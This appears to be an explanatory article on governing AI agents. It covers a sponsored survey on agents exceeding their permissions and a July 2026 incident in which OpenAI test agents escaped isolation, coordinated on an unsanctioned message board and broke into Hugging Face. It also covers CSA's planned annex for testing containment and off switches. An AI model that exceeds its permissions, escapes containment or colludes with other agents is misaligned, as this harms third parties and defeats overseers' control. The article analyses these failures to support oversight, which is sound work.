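CSA ran the survey online in September and November 2025 and received 445 responses from IT and security staff. Zenity, which sells security software for AI agents, paid for it and helped write the questions, though CSA's analysts interpreted the answers. Zenity benefits if companies believe agents often misbehave. The press release omits how CSA found its respondents and what counted as an incident, so the figures may not hold for companies in general.

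Zenity's chief executive, Ben Kliger, also overstated the results. He said violations were "routine for 9 in 10 organizations", apparently because only 8 percent of respondents said their agents never exceeded their permissions. But about 39 percent neither reported a violation nor ruled one out. Some of them may not have known, since only 16 percent of respondents were highly confident that they could detect threats specific to agents.

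Only 15 percent of the survey's respondents said that all or most of their agents (76 to 100 percent) had a defined owner. In the furniture maker's case, an agent without an owner would have nobody to read its log or revise its spending limit. *AI Beyond Prompts* (2026), a webcast notice from the security training company SANS, cites a separate survey in which 74 percent of organisations were already running agents that need their own credentials. That supports Yeoh's concern about machine identities, although SANS sells training on the subject.

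### After the break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for cybersecurity skills broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. OpenAI had meant to keep the agents isolated. METR (August 2026), an independent evaluator, found in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* that about 1,200 agents had communicated on an unsanctioned message board and about 700 had joined the attack. TechRadar's *Why are so many AI models going 'rogue'?* described the attack as one of a series of similar escapes that summer.

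Checking suppliers would have done little for Hugging Face, because the agents were part of another company's internal test, not a product Hugging Face had bought. Customers can refuse to buy from a supplier with poor controls, an option that bystanders don't have. Shared responsibility has the same gap, because it covers only the supplier and its customer.

Access limits apply to a case like this, but OpenAI's limits failed. The furniture maker's limits are still worth having, since an invoice agent with a narrow login can do much less damage than one with access to the company's whole network. But a written limit is not enough if a capable agent can find a way around it. Someone has to test the limit by having agents try to escape, preferably many agents working together.

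The Cloud Security Alliance (CSA) published two responses in August. Its *Four AI Escapes* (2026) treats containment failures at OpenAI and Anthropic as a problem in how AI companies govern their own tests. Anthropic was already in the STAR for AI register by May, so an entry there doesn't guarantee that a company can contain its models. The entry may still have been accurate, because it probably covered the services Anthropic sells and not its internal tests.

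The Cloud Security Alliance's *Downwind AI Escapes* (2026), also titled "Downwind of the Labs", compares the escapes to industrial accidents and considers how they might lead to regulation. The comparison suits Hugging Face's position. People who live near a chemical plant rely on safety laws, inspectors and the right to sue for protection, rather than on sending the plant a questionnaire. This takes CSA beyond the cloud model, in which customers put pressure on suppliers by choosing what to buy.

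CSA's more practical answer is the STAR for AI Catastrophic Risk Annex, a planned set of extra controls for AI systems that could cause large-scale, irreversible harm. CSA announced it in April 2026, so it wasn't a response to the break-in. According to CSA's *Catastrophic Risk Annex*, Yeoh leads the project with Daniele Catteddu, CSA's Chief Technology Officer. Coefficient Giving, a philanthropic organisation that supports work on AI safety, funds it. The grant reduces CSA's commercial interest in the research, but the project is due to end with new entries in CSA's own register.

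The annex is meant to test what a system does as well as what its owner has written down. The Cloud Security Alliance gives examples such as checking that an agent can't bypass human approval and that an off switch works under pressure. The evidence would include logs, the results of simulated attacks and records of emergency drills. For the invoice agent, an auditor might try to make it send a $5,000 payment without human approval. The auditor might then switch the agent off halfway through a batch of payments and see whether the furniture maker could undo them.

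Under the April plan, CSA would draft the controls by September 2026 and work out how to test them by December. Trial assessments with AI companies and other organisations would follow in the first half of 2027, and the project would finish in December 2027. The annex therefore can't yet show whether a company can contain its agents. The trials are also voluntary, and it is unclear whether they will cover models a company is still testing internally, as OpenAI was in July.

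Yeoh doesn't appear to have commented publicly on the break-in, although he may have discussed it in a talk that nobody wrote up. The Cloud Security Alliance (2026) quoted only Reavis when it promoted the annex again on 5 August, about two weeks after news of the escapes began to spread.
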